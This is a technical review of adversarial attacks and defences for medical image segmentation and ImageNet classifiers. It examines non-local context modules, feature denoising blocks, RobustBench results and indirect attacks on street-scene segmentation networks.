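He and colleagues argue that noise at one pixel weakens as the network combines that pixel with related ones. This is correct for random noise, because averaging N positions divides the variance of independent noise by N. If the 64 positions of the smallest map all have the same true value s, plus independent noise with a variance of 1, their plain average is s plus noise with a variance of 1/64. The typical size of the noise therefore falls from 1 to 1/8.

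If an attacker shifts all 64 features by the same amount δ, the average becomes s + δ. Averaging does not reduce the shift, and it would not do so with 4,096 positions either.

A white-box perturbation behaves much more like the shared shift. The attacker computes the gradient through the averaging step and moves each pixel in the direction that pushes the average the harmful way. The pixel changes may have mixed signs and look like noise, but they push the average in the same direction, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model.

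The module reduces even random noise less than a plain average would. Its weights are unequal, and averaging three positions with the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 divides the variance by only 1.96, about as much as averaging two positions equally. The residual connection also adds back xᵢ and its noise. With 64 equally weighted positions and a W that passes the average through unchanged, zᵢ has the value 2s and a noise variance of 1 + 3/64. Relative to the signal, the noise falls by about half, whereas the average alone would cut it to an eighth. A network could come closer to an eighth by learning a larger W.

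An attacker can also change the weights, because they depend on the features. Raising one dot product by 0.7 roughly doubles that position's weight before normalisation.

Averaging has had some success elsewhere in medical imaging. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that Taghanaki and colleagues made classifiers more robust by replacing max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, so a disturbance to one value can pass through at full size. Averaging four values reduces that disturbance to a quarter. But if the attacker raises all four values by the same amount, both kinds of pooling pass on the whole change.

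### Linked pixels and anatomy

He and colleagues also argue that when an attacker tries to force a wrong label at one pixel, the gradient in the backward pass reaches all the pixels linked to it. They expect this to increase the intensity of the perturbation until the altered image differs noticeably from the original.

A fixed budget rules this out, since no pixel can change by more than ε. The paper's attack also uses only the sign of the gradient, so a stronger gradient doesn't produce a larger step. Under L∞, the attacker can perturb more pixels without using more of the budget. The argument therefore works only if no harmful perturbation exists within the budget, and it gives little reason to believe that. Links between pixels might even help the attacker, who can then use distant pixels to change a label. An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, such as Carlini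 and Wagner's, could test the original argument directly. If the argument is right, that perturbation should be larger with the module than without it.

Their remaining argument is that the human body has a fairly stable layout and that the left and right lungs provide information about each other. To remove the left lung from the segmentation, an attacker must also disturb the right one, because the network could otherwise use it as evidence that the left lung is there.

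This is partly right. A network that returned the same average pair of lungs for every X-ray would be immune to every perturbation and would still overlap most patients' lungs reasonably well. But a Dice score of 0.97 on clean images requires the network to trace each patient's own lungs. It gets that outline from pixels the attacker controls, and the attacker may perturb both lungs at once.

It is also unclear how the module would represent the layout. The pairwise weights depend on the features' content and have no separate term for their positions. Shuffling the N positions would only reorder the non-local operation's output vectors and would leave the context vector e unchanged. The module can use geometry only if earlier layers have encoded position in the features, which convolutional layers can do to some extent.

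### The lung and skin experiments

For lungs, He and colleagues used the 247 chest X-rays in the Japanese Society of Radiological Technology (JSRT) dataset, 124 for training and 123 for testing. For skin lesions, they used the 2016 International Symposium on Biomedical Imaging (ISBI) dataset, with 900 training and 379 test images. They reduced all images to 256 by 256 pixels and used an 18-layer ResNet for lungs and a 50-layer one for skin.

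He and colleagues attacked the networks with targeted iterative FGSM. The target was the inverted mask, which labels every lung pixel as background and every background pixel as lung. The attack lowered the loss for this target in steps of size 1 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. They tested 18 budgets from 0.5 to 32 and set the number of steps with Kurakin and colleagues' rule, which gives 36 steps at ε = 32. The largest budget is an eighth of the full pixel range and four times the common budget of 8.

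At ε = 32, the average Dice score on lungs fell from 0.971 to 0.963, and the Jaccard score from 0.945 to 0.929. On skin, Dice fell from 0.907 to 0.801 and Jaccard from 0.844 to 0.704. The gap to a perfect Dice score grew from 0.029 to 0.037 on lungs but more than doubled on skin, from 0.093 to 0.199.

He and colleagues attacked five existing segmentation networks (SLSDeep, NWCN, U-Net, InvertedNet and CDNN) in the same way. NLCEN had the highest scores under the strongest attack on both datasets. In the paper's examples at ε = 32, all of the other networks except SLSDeep produced very poor lung outlines, and all five failed on skin lesions. NLCEN also had the best accuracy on clean skin images and nearly the best on clean lung images, so the modules added robustness without sacrificing ordinary performance.

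They attribute the larger drop on skin to the lack of context, since a lesion can have almost any shape and the surrounding skin gives little information about it. This fits the anatomy argument, but the two experiments also differ in ResNet size, number of training images and type of picture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of anatomy.

### Removing the module and adding it elsewhere

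NLCEN differs from the five other networks in many ways, so its advantage could come from the ResNet or the pyramid. To check this, He and colleagues first trained NLCEN on the lung images without any NLCE modules. They then froze its layers and trained three versions on top of them: one with only the non-local operation, one with only the codebook and channel scaling, and one with the complete module. Finally, they unfroze all the layers and trained the complete network further.

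Each half of the module improved the scores under attack, the complete module improved them more, and the final round of training improved them further. Freezing the layers was sensible because it kept the rest of the network identical, so the differences between the frozen versions come from the added parts.

He and colleagues also put the module into the five other networks. In four of them, they placed one module between the last layer that shrinks the feature map and the first that enlarges it. They put two modules in the fifth, NWCN, which consists of two subnetworks. They trained the modified networks from scratch and tested them on the lung images. All five scored considerably higher with the module than without it, so the benefit doesn't depend on the feature pyramid.

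These comparisons are good evidence that adding the module makes this attack less effective, but they don't show why. The module may have removed harmful perturbations within the budget, or it may have made them harder for the attack to find, and either would produce the same results. Adding k-winners-take-all to a network also improved its scores, until Tramèr and colleagues used a better attack.

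### Comparison with adversarial training

The lung result is remarkable compared with those for other networks. Dong and colleagues attacked a U-Net on 750 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 database and on skin images from a 2017 dermoscopy challenge. They ran PGD with three different losses and repeated the tests after adversarial training. They also generated perturbations on a different network, SegNet, and applied them to the ordinary U-Net. The table gives the range of results where they used several losses.

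| Network and attack | Budget (0 to 255) | Lung Dice, clean | Lung Dice, attacked | Skin Dice, clean | Skin Dice, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLCEN, white-box | 32 | 0.971 | 0.963 | 0.907 | 0.801 |
| U-Net, white-box | 8 | 0.988 | 0.246–0.350 | 0.883 | 0.140–0.255 |
| U-Net with adversarial training, white-box | 8 | 0.981 | 0.860–0.887 | 0.867 | 0.694–0.700 |
| U-Net, perturbations made on SegNet | 8 | 0.988 | 0.856–0.931 | 0.883 | 0.780–0.804 |

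The datasets, networks and attack goals differ, so small differences between the rows are not meaningful. The lung figures are still hard to reconcile. An adversarially trained U-Net lost about 0.1 of its Dice score to perturbations with a budget of 8, made on another network without using the U-Net. NLCEN, which never trained on a perturbed image, lost 0.008 to a white-box attack with four times that budget.

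The ordinary U-Net lost most of its score under attack, so lung X-rays are evidently not inherently safe from attack. Either the non-local context encoder (NLCE) module is far more effective than adversarial training, or the attack on it was too weak. The architecture might explain the result, but a result this strong needs testing with an attack designed to defeat the module.

### How hard the attack tried

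The test has one real strength, which is that He and colleagues' attack used the loss towards the inverted mask. With two classes, the untargeted cross-entropy loss gives almost no gradient at pixels that the network labels correctly with high confidence. The gradient of the loss towards the inverted mask, taken with respect to the logits, is proportional to the probability of the correct label, so the attack concentrated on the pixels it still had to flip. The numerical underflow that can stall PGD on an overconfident classifier is therefore unlikely to explain their result.

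Their main experiments used only this family of attack, with one loss and no random starts. Thirty-six steps is very few for a budget of 32, because with steps of size 1, a pixel can move the wrong way only twice and still reach the edge of the budget. Auto-PGD avoids this by taking larger early steps. In *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021) compared the two attacks on their own segmentation network, trained on clean images for ten medical tasks. The area under the curve of Dice score against budget was 0.48 under ordinary PGD and 0.30 under Auto-PGD with the same type of loss. They concluded that earlier work had probably underestimated how vulnerable medical segmentation is.

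The choice of loss also affects how strong the attack is. On Dong and colleagues' X-rays, PGD reduced the ordinary U-Net's Dice score to 0.350 with cross-entropy and to 0.246 with a loss based on Dice. He and colleagues took their gradient only from the refined segmentation, a natural choice because that is the one they scored. But the four coarse segmentations might supply a more useful gradient if the refined path gives a poor one.

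He and colleagues also report no black-box attacks in the main paper, either by querying the network or by transferring perturbations from another network. Such attacks are practical on medical images. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* (2026) found that a U-Net was vulnerable to black-box attacks limited to 500 queries. Daza and colleagues' version of Square Attack also consistently found harmful perturbations, though it took much more computation than their other attacks.

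Finally, the lung experiment doesn't raise the attack budget far enough to make the network fail. A score that hardly changes as the budget grows is one warning sign of masked gradients. A budget of 128 is enough to turn every X-ray plain grey, so the network's outlines must deteriorate by that point. If an attack didn't make them worse even then, the attack itself would be faulty.

### What an adaptive attack could use

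There appears to be no public code for the module, no independent re-evaluation of it and no published attempt to break it. Dong and colleagues describe NLCE as a plug-and-play way to strengthen segmentation networks, but their benchmark concerns adversarial training. *An Efficient Defending Mechanism Against Image Attacking on Medical Image Segmentation Models* (Le and colleagues, 2022) cites it while proposing a different kind of defence.

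The design doesn't necessarily mask gradients. The module contains no rounding or randomness, so an attacker has no obvious need for backward pass differentiable approximation or averaging over noise. The residual connection also gives the gradient a direct route around the non-local operation. Saturation is the more likely problem. If one dot product is much larger than the others, its position gets nearly all the weight, and small changes to the features hardly affect the average. The soft assignment to codewords can saturate in the same way. The sigmoid is nearly flat when its input is far from zero, and a channel with a factor close to 0 passes on almost no gradient.

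An attacker could begin by running PGD for 1,000 steps from several random starts, with larger initial steps. This would have been slow in 2019. He et al. needed two hours on one graphics card to generate the attacked lung images for a single budget. If that figure refers to the 36-step attack, 1,000 steps from one starting point would have taken more than two days. If the longer attack also failed, the attacker could treat the weights and scaling factors as constants when computing the gradient, or change the image until its context vector matched that of another patient.

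The ablation experiment's version of NLCEN without any modules could be used for a check that takes less computation than longer white-box attacks. It has the same frozen layers as the versions with modules, so it is an unusually good substitute for making transferable perturbations. If perturbations made on this simpler network damaged the protected one more than the white-box attack did, that would show that the white-box attack had missed harmful perturbations within the perturbation budget. If they did little damage, the longer white-box attacks would still be necessary, since k-winners-take-all passed a similar test.

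## Non-local denoising combined with adversarial training

The robustness claims for the non-local context encoder come from tests on networks that never trained on perturbed images. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, instead added non-local operations to an image classifier and trained it adversarially. They compared it with an adversarially trained classifier that lacked these operations, and published their trained networks so other researchers could attack them.

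### Noisy feature maps

The idea came from looking at pictures of a network's internal features. Xie and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In one example, changing each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 256 made the network label a digital clock as a space heater. On the clean photograph, a feature map from the middle of the network was active mainly where the clock was. On the perturbed one, it was also active across the irrelevant background.

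The attack budget limits how much each pixel can change, but not how much the features can. The disturbance to the features tends to grow from layer to layer, and Xie and colleagues argue that it eventually overwhelms the true signal. Removing the disturbance inside the network might therefore help more than filtering the image.

They admit that they could not measure this noise properly. Adding a block and retraining the network changes the size and distribution of all its features, so a given amount of "noise" in one network has no clear equivalent in another. They published feature maps from before and after the new operation, and the later maps look much cleaner. But a clean-looking map can still lead to a wrong label, so the case for the defence depends on its accuracy under attack.

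### The denoising block

The block's denoising operation replaces the feature at each position with some kind of average. A 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels of the result by multiplying the features at each position by a learned matrix, W, and a residual connection adds the original feature back. He and colleagues' non-local step has the same form but averages transformed features, g(xⱼ). This block averages the features xⱼ themselves, so each channel of the average still corresponds to the same channel of the input.

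Xie and colleagues tried two kinds of weights for the non-local average. The Gaussian version uses the same exponential weights as He and colleagues' module, except that it first divides each dot product by √d, where d is the number of channels. This is the same computation as self-attention, the main component of transformer networks. The dot-product version uses xᵢ · xⱼ as the weight and divides by the number of positions, so it has no parameters of its own.

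The dot-product version isn't an average, because its weights need not add up to one. Suppose three positions have one-dimensional features 2, 1 and 0. The weights at the first position are 4/3, 2/3 and 0, so the output is about 3.3, larger than any of the features, whereas a Gaussian average always stays between the smallest and largest feature. Doubling all three features makes the dot-product output eight times as large.

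They also tested three filters that use only a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. The bilateral filter keeps the feature-dependent weights, the mean filter weights all nine positions equally, and the median filter takes the middle value in each channel. If the nine values are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 40, their mean is 6.3 and their median is 2, so the median removes an isolated outlier almost entirely.

The standard design adds a denoising block at the end of each of the four main stages of a ResNet-152. All layers train together, using only images perturbed by PGD with 30 steps of size 1 and a budget of 16. Adversarially training the ResNet-152 without these blocks took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

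### Where the accuracy came from

Under a 10-step PGD attack, the network with denoising blocks correctly labelled 55.7% of the ImageNet validation images. The best earlier result was 27.9%, from adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which trains a network to give similar logits to a clean image and its perturbed copy. The denoising blocks account for only a small part of the 27.8-point difference.

With Xie and colleagues' adversarial training, a ResNet-101 without denoising blocks reached 49.7%, 21.8 points above the ALP network. The two systems differed in architecture and implementation as well as training method, so no single change explains this gap. The deeper ResNet-152 raised the score by 2.8 points to 52.5%, and the denoising blocks added another 3.2 points.

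The 27.9% is also a doubtful reference point. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the ALP network that its designers had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy significantly, and an attack of up to 1,000 steps reduced it to 0.6%. The designers accepted this result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

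Xie and colleagues' networks were much more robust to long attacks. After 2,000 steps, the ResNet-152 kept 39.2% accuracy without denoising and 42.6% with it. Both figures were about 13 points lower than under the 10-step attack, and the gap between them had hardly changed. If the blocks had only slowed the attack down, the gap should have shrunk as the number of steps grew. Accuracy also fell very little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

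After adversarial training, the ResNet-152 scored 62.3% on clean images without the denoising blocks and 65.3% with them, a gain of 3.0 points, which is nearly as large as the gain under attack. Under the 2,000-step attack, the network kept 63% of its clean accuracy without the blocks and 65% with them. The blocks may therefore make an adversarially trained network a better classifier in general, without making its correct answers much harder to overturn.

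With ordinary training, the blocks made no significant difference to clean accuracy. The plain ResNet-152 scored 78.9%, and all the variants scored within about 0.2 points of it. Xie and colleagues report no attacks on these ordinarily trained networks, so their experiments do not test whether denoising blocks provide robustness on their own, as He and colleagues claim their segmentation module does.

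### Control experiments

Adding blocks also adds parameters, which might help by themselves. To test this, Xie and colleagues built a "null" block with the 1×1 convolution and the residual connection but no denoising operation. It has the same number of parameters as the mean, median and dot-product blocks. They also added four standard ResNet blocks to make a ResNet-164. All these networks had the same adversarial training.

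In white-box attacks of up to 100 steps, every kind of denoising block beat the plain ResNet-152, the null block and the ResNet-164, so extra parameters alone don't explain the gain. The Gaussian non-local block did best, but only marginally ahead of the dot-product one. Even the plain mean filter helped, which surprised Xie and colleagues because it blurs useful detail along with noise.

They then removed parts of the Gaussian block:

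| Block | Accuracy after 10 steps | Accuracy after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.7% | 45.5% |
| Without the 1×1 convolution | 52.1% | 36.8% |
| Without the residual connection | training failed | training failed |

Without the 1×1 convolution, the denoising network is less robust than the plain ResNet-152. Its accuracy is 36.8% after 100 attack steps, while the plain network still has 39.2% after 2,000. Xie and colleagues conclude that the network must learn how to combine the average with the original features, because averaging removes signal as well as noise.

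Because the matrix W can have negative entries, the network could also learn to subtract the average in some channels, which would emphasise differences between positions instead of smoothing them. The accuracy figures can't show which the trained blocks do, but measuring W in the published networks would be a simple way to find out.

### Perturbations from other teams

For a black-box test, Xie and colleagues used the five strongest attacks from the 2017 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD). They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. The perturbation budget was 32, twice the one used in training.

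| Network | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| Winner of the 2017 defence competition | 0.04% |
| ResNet-152 with adversarial training | 43.1% |
| With four null blocks | 44.1% |
| With four dot-product blocks | 46.2% |
| With four Gaussian blocks | 46.4% |
| With a Gaussian block after every residual block | 49.5% |

Most of the improvement again came from adversarial training. The null blocks added one point, and the non-local averages added about two more. The local filters scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, no better than the null blocks, although they had helped against white-box attacks. Information from distant positions may therefore matter more against perturbations made on other networks. The network in the last row had the largest gain, 6.4 points, but some of that could come from added capacity, because the table has no network with a null block after every residual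 block.

A ResNeXt-101, again with a denoising block after every residual block, also won the defence track of the 2018 competition. It correctly classified 50.6% of a secret set of images under all 48 competing attacks, against 40.8% for the runner-up and less than 10% for every other team. This is good evidence of resistance to attackers who could not see the network's parameters. But under a 100-step white-box attack, its accuracy was only 40.4%, lower than the 45.5% of the ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks, although the comparison is loose because the training settings differed slightly.

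### Random targets

Every white-box attack in these experiments tried to make the network predict a specific wrong class, which Xie and colleagues chose at random for each image. This is much harder than causing any misclassification. More than a hundred ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so an untargeted attack on a photograph of a beagle can succeed by making the network label it as a similar hound. A random target is far more likely to be something unlike a beagle, such as a teapot or a bridge.

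Engstrom and colleagues had already made this point about ALP. Although an attack that can reach any chosen class is stronger than one that can only cause some error, a defence that resists only attacks with random targets is weaker than one that resists untargeted attacks. Athalye and colleagues had recommended targeted attacks for ImageNet, but Engstrom and colleagues reply that this advice was for judging attacks, not for showing that a defence is secure.

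They also object to random targets in adversarial training, because pushing an image towards a random class does not solve the inner, worst-case problem in Mądry and colleagues' formula. Xie and colleagues used random targets in both training and testing, so they tested their networks against the same kind of attack they had trained them on.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, attacked the published ResNet-152 networks, with and without denoising, on the first 1,000 test images. The attack was untargeted and used the difference between logits as its loss. At the original budget of 16, accuracy fell to 6.3% without denoising and 7.5% with it. They also trained their own versions of both networks and tested them at a budget of 4, where the network without denoising was slightly more accurate.

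| Test of the adversarially trained ResNet-152 | Without denoising | With denoising | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 62.3% | 65.3% | +3.0 |
| Random targets, budget 16, 10 steps | 52.5% | 55.7% | +3.2 |
| Random targets, budget 16, 2,000 steps | 39.2% | 42.6% | +3.4 |
| Untargeted, budget 16 | 6.3% | 7.5% | +1.2 |
| Untargeted, budget 4, networks trained by Qin and colleagues | 39.7% | 38.9% | −0.8 |

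With 1,000 images, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the last row does not show a difference. In the row for an untargeted attack with a budget of 16, the difference is 12 more correct images out of 1,000. These tests show that the denoising network has little robustness at that budget against an attacker who accepts any wrong label, and that the advantage of the blocks may not carry over to a smaller budget. They do not break the defence in Carlini and colleagues' sense, because Xie and colleagues made their white-box claim only for random targets.

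Qin and colleagues suspect that a budget of 16 is too large for ImageNet, because the perturbations were visible. In their attacked images, parts of objects from other classes appeared on top of the original object. Later work on ImageNet mostly uses a budget of 4.

Two other groups attacked the published denoising network but did not test the matching network without the blocks. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, ran 50 steps of untargeted PGD from 20 starting points, with a budget of 4. They compared ordinary random starts with starts chosen by two gradient steps that pushed the logits in a random direction, which spreads the network's outputs at those starts more widely. Accuracy was 43.5% with the ordinary starts and 42.3% with the chosen ones. The small drop suggests that ordinary PGD was already working reasonably well.

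*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compared eight ImageNet classifiers, seven of them with a defence, and found that the denoising network was the most robust to untargeted white-box attacks. They take this mainly as evidence for PGD adversarial training. The other defences were methods such as JPEG compression, random resizing and ALP, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the denoising blocks. On CIFAR-10, they also found that one defence could beat another at a small budget and lose to it at a larger one, so they recommend comparing whole curves instead of single scores.

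None of these three re-tests used AutoAttack. Testing with even a good untargeted attack may overestimate a network's robustness. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues found that one adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 55.3% to 49.8% when they targeted each wrong class in turn. They did not repeat this on ImageNet, where going through 1,000 classes could take several days on 50 graphics cards.

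### Depth and smooth activations

Qin and colleagues also tested two simpler changes to the architecture on CIFAR-10. They used WideResNets, which have more channels per layer than ordinary ResNets, and trained them with four methods: standard adversarial training, TRADES, CURE and their own local linearity regulariser (LLR). TRADES balances accuracy on clean images against stability under perturbation. CURE penalises curvature in the loss, and LLR penalises the gap between the loss and a linear approximation of it around each image.

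Increasing the depth from 28 to 40 layers slightly improved accuracy under their strongest attack with all four methods. The gain was 0.1 points with CURE, about 1 point with adversarial training and with TRADES, and 1.7 points with LLR.

The other change was to replace ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eˣ), which has nearly the same shape but no corner at zero. Its gradient changes gradually, which might help the attack used in training find better perturbations. The 40-layer network improved from 46.9% to 49.8% with standard adversarial training, but fell slightly from 50.8% to 50.5% with TRADES.

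The choice of training method mattered more than either change. With the same 40-layer softplus network, accuracy ranged from 45.5% with CURE to 52.8% with LLR. On ImageNet at a budget of 4, LLR raised the accuracy of a ResNet-152 from 39.7% to 47.0%, while denoising blocks gave no measurable gain. LLR also took 7 hours to train, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training on the same hardware.

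### Newer architectures on ImageNet

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks adversarially robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) re-tests some of its ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 images, with a budget of 4/255. The table below uses RobustBench's labels, which give the first author and year of the work each network came from.

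| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B (Mo, 2022) | 87.8 | 75.3% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| Swin-B (Rodriguez-Munoz, 2024) | 87.8 | 79.1% | 55.6% | 53.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2 (Salman, 2020) | 68.9 | 70.5% | 43.7% | 40.0% |
| WideResNet-50-2 (Chen, 2024) | 68.9 | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| XCiT-S12 (Debenedetti, 2022) | 26.3 | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
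| XCiT-L12 (Debenedetti, 2022) | 103.8 | 75.8% | 52.1% | 49.6% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem (Singh, 2023) | 22.8 | 73.4% | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem (Singh, 2023) | 28.6 | 73.4% | 55.1% | 50.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S with convolutional stem (Singh, 2023) | 50.3 | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.6% |
| Network built on design rules for robustness (Peng, 2023) | 104.1 | 74.6% | 51.9% | 49.6% |

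Swin, XCiT and ViT are transformers, while ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. A standard vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches and converts each patch into a vector in one step. A convolutional stem replaces this step with a few small convolutions.

The two Swin-B networks have the same architecture and size, but their AutoAttack scores differ by 14.3 points. Differences in training must account for nearly all of this gap. Comparing architectures from different research groups can therefore be very misleading, because the training may differ more than the designs do. Size is just as unreliable a guide across groups. Peng's network has more than four times as many parameters as Singh's ViT-S but almost the same score. Within one group's work, larger networks did better, and the large XCiT scored 6.5 points higher than the small one.

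Singh's ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T provide a rough test of whether global context improves robustness. A ViT uses self-attention, a non-local operation, in every block, whereas ConvNeXt relies on local convolutions. The two networks come from the same work and have similar sizes and the same clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, ViT-S scores 49.5% and ConvNeXt-T scores 50.1%. They differ in many other ways, but if mixing features from the whole image gave substantial robustness by itself, the transformer should have had a clear advantage.

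The choice of attack can also change which architecture looks better. Under 100 steps of PGD, Chen's WideResNet beats the small XCiT by 2.4 points, but under AutoAttack it loses by 0.7. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports similar gaps between PGD and AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for three adversarially trained WideResNets, each with an added component called FTA2C. They scored 52.7% to 54.4% under 20 steps of PGD and 48.1% to 50.2% under AutoAttack. This drop of four to five points is larger than the gain from denoising that Xie and colleagues measured under PGD.

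The highest ImageNet score in *VanillaBench* (2026), a survey of RobustBench, is 62.12% under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, with 78.80% on clean images. A Swin-L transformer achieved it with MeanSparse, which is added to an already trained network to suppress small variations of its features around their mean. Like the denoising blocks, MeanSparse changes how a robust network processes its features, so the score depends on the original network's training as well as on MeanSparse.

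*VanillaBench* also compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and finds that adversarial training still substantially lowers clean accuracy. In Xie and colleagues' figures, it lowered the clean accuracy of the plain ResNet-152 by 16.6 percentage points and that of the denoising network by 13.8.

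## How global context spreads a local perturbation

The context encoder and the denoising blocks both rely on non-local connections to correct distorted features. But when these connections let every output draw on every position, a perturbation in one corner of the image can distort all the outputs.

### One position among 4,096

A 3 by 3 convolution passes a change at one position to at most nine output positions. The context encoder's largest feature map is 64 by 64, so a change at one edge needs 63 such layers to reach the opposite edge. A non-local layer spreads the change to every position in one step.

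A non-local average weights the values g(xⱼ) by the softmax of the scores θ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ). In transformer terms, θ(xᵢ) is the query at position i and φ(xⱼ) is the key at position j. Changing the feature xⱼ changes both the value and the key at position j, and the key affects that position's score for every output.

Suppose that all 4,096 scores are equal. Each position then has a weight of 1/4,096, or about 0.024%, so raising one value by 100 raises each output by only 0.024. If the attacker also raises that position's score by 10, its weight becomes

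e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 4,095) = 22,026 / 26,121 ≈ 0.84

The other 4,095 positions share the remaining 16% of the weight, and raising this position's value by 100 now raises the output by 84. Raising its score by 5 would give it only 3.5% of the weight, and raising the score by 8.3 would give it about half.

A small change to the features can raise the score by 10, because the score is a sum over many channels. If a query is 0.5 in each of 256 channels, adding 0.08 to every channel of the key raises the score by 10.24. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument applies here too. However, one key can take over the whole map only if it scores highly with all the queries, so the queries must point in roughly similar directions.

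The residual connection limits the damage because it preserves each position's own feature. But a perturbation can also spread globally through the context encoder's codebook. A feature's weights over the codewords add up to one even if the feature is far from all of them, so a single extreme feature can add an extreme difference to the totals that determine the channel scaling.

### Changing the road to hide a car

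Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, tested whether an attacker can change the labels of one region by altering only another. They used Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with a label for every pixel. The attacker could alter static parts of the scene, such as road and buildings, and tried to make the network label vehicles and people as the nearest background class. A successful attack makes the output look like an ordinary street without cars.

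The attack uses two masks. The perturbation mask M is 1 where the attacker may change the image and 0 elsewhere. The target mask F is 1 where the attacker wants a new label. With t for the wanted labels, p for the labels predicted on the clean image and J for the cross-entropy at one pixel, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

Σ J(tⱼ, f(x + M⊙δ)ⱼ) over pixels with F = 1, plus Σ J(pⱼ, f(x + M⊙δ)ⱼ) over pixels with F = 0

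The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first sum moves the targets to their new labels, and the second keeps the rest of the segmentation as it was. The attack is indirect when the two masks do not overlap.

Nakka and Salzmann ran up to 100 steps of PGD on 150 images, each 1,024 pixels wide and 512 high, in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the area. They stopped the attack once 90% of the target pixels had the wanted label, so 90% is roughly the highest possible score. To move the perturbation further away, they allowed changes only beyond a minimum distance from any vehicle or person. The table gives the share of target pixels that took the wanted label under the L∞ attack.

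| Network | Source of wider context | At least 50 pixels away | At least 100 | At least 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | Stacked convolutions only | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | Convolutions with gaps between the positions they read | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | Attention over positions and channels | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | Pooling over regions of several sizes | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | Learned links between all positions | 71% | 65% | 47% |
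| U-Net | Shrinking the feature map, then enlarging it | 70% | 60% | 47% |

The U-Net row comes from the appendix to Nakka and Salzmann's earlier version of the paper. Of these networks, DANet is the most similar to the non-local defences, because its position attention is also a weighted sum over all positions. From 100 pixels away, the attack relabelled 43% of DANet's target pixels and none of FCN's.

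The distance experiments used a very large budget, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a distance of 100 pixels, the largest change in an image averaged between 0.25 and 0.47, depending on the network. Even the lowest average, about 64 steps out of 255, is twice the largest budget in the tests of the context encoder. Changes of this size are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the perturbations as imperceptible.

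The attacker needed much smaller changes when they could alter every static pixel, including those next to the cars. With a budget of 0.01, about 2.5 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, Nakka and Salzmann relabelled 79% of the target pixels on DANet and 85% on both PSPNet and PSANet, compared with 56% on DRN and 29% on FCN.

### Choosing where to put the patch

To find the most sensitive places in an image, Nakka and Salzmann divided the static area into rectangles of 60 by 120 pixels. They then searched for a perturbation δ with an added penalty, λ Σₜ ‖Mₜ⊙δ‖₂, where Mₜ selects one rectangle. The penalty sums the perturbation's Euclidean length in each rectangle, without squaring it, which tends to reduce the perturbation to zero in the less useful rectangles. The attacker keeps the rectangles with the largest perturbations and optimises again within them, without the penalty.

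When the attacker perturbed only 5% of the static area, the attack still relabelled 44% of the target pixels on PSANet, 21% on both PSPNet and DANet, 4.5% on DRN and 1% on FCN. On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, perturbing the same share relabelled 69% of the target pixels on PSANet and 12% on FCN.

The PASCAL VOC results also suggest that the attack was not always as strong as it could be. On PSANet, its success rate rose from 68% to 80% when the share of untouched pixels rose from 75% to 90%. An attacker who can change more pixels should normally do at least as well, so the search over the larger area probably did not find the best perturbation.

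They also trained universal patches, each a single pattern that works on any image. Each patch sat at the centre of the image and could change pixels by up to 0.3. They trained the patches on 100 Cityscapes images to change as many labels as possible anywhere in the image, then tested them on 400 others. A patch covering 2.3% of the image changed 60% of the labels on PSANet, but only 11% on PSPNet, 10% on DANet, 8% on DRN and 4% on FCN. A patch covering 9% changed 90% on PSANet, 83% on PSPNet and 42% on DANet, compared with 28% on DRN and 18% on FCN.

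FCN's advantage was less clear on PASCAL VOC. Patches covering 1% of the image changed 6% of FCN's labels and 4% of PSANet's. Patches covering 2.3% changed 7% and 8%, respectively. PSANet did much worse only with larger patches. Those covering 4% of the image changed 28% of its labels, compared with 10% of FCN's.

Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate segmentation networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks because they use more context. The evidence for the link with accuracy is weak. FCN and DANet had almost the same mIoU on clean images, 0.66 and 0.67, but very different vulnerabilities. The U-Net, which Nakka and Salzmann trained themselves, reached an mIoU of only 0.337, yet the attack worked about as well against it as against PSANet. U-Net has no non-local module, so a network can spread a perturbation widely without one.

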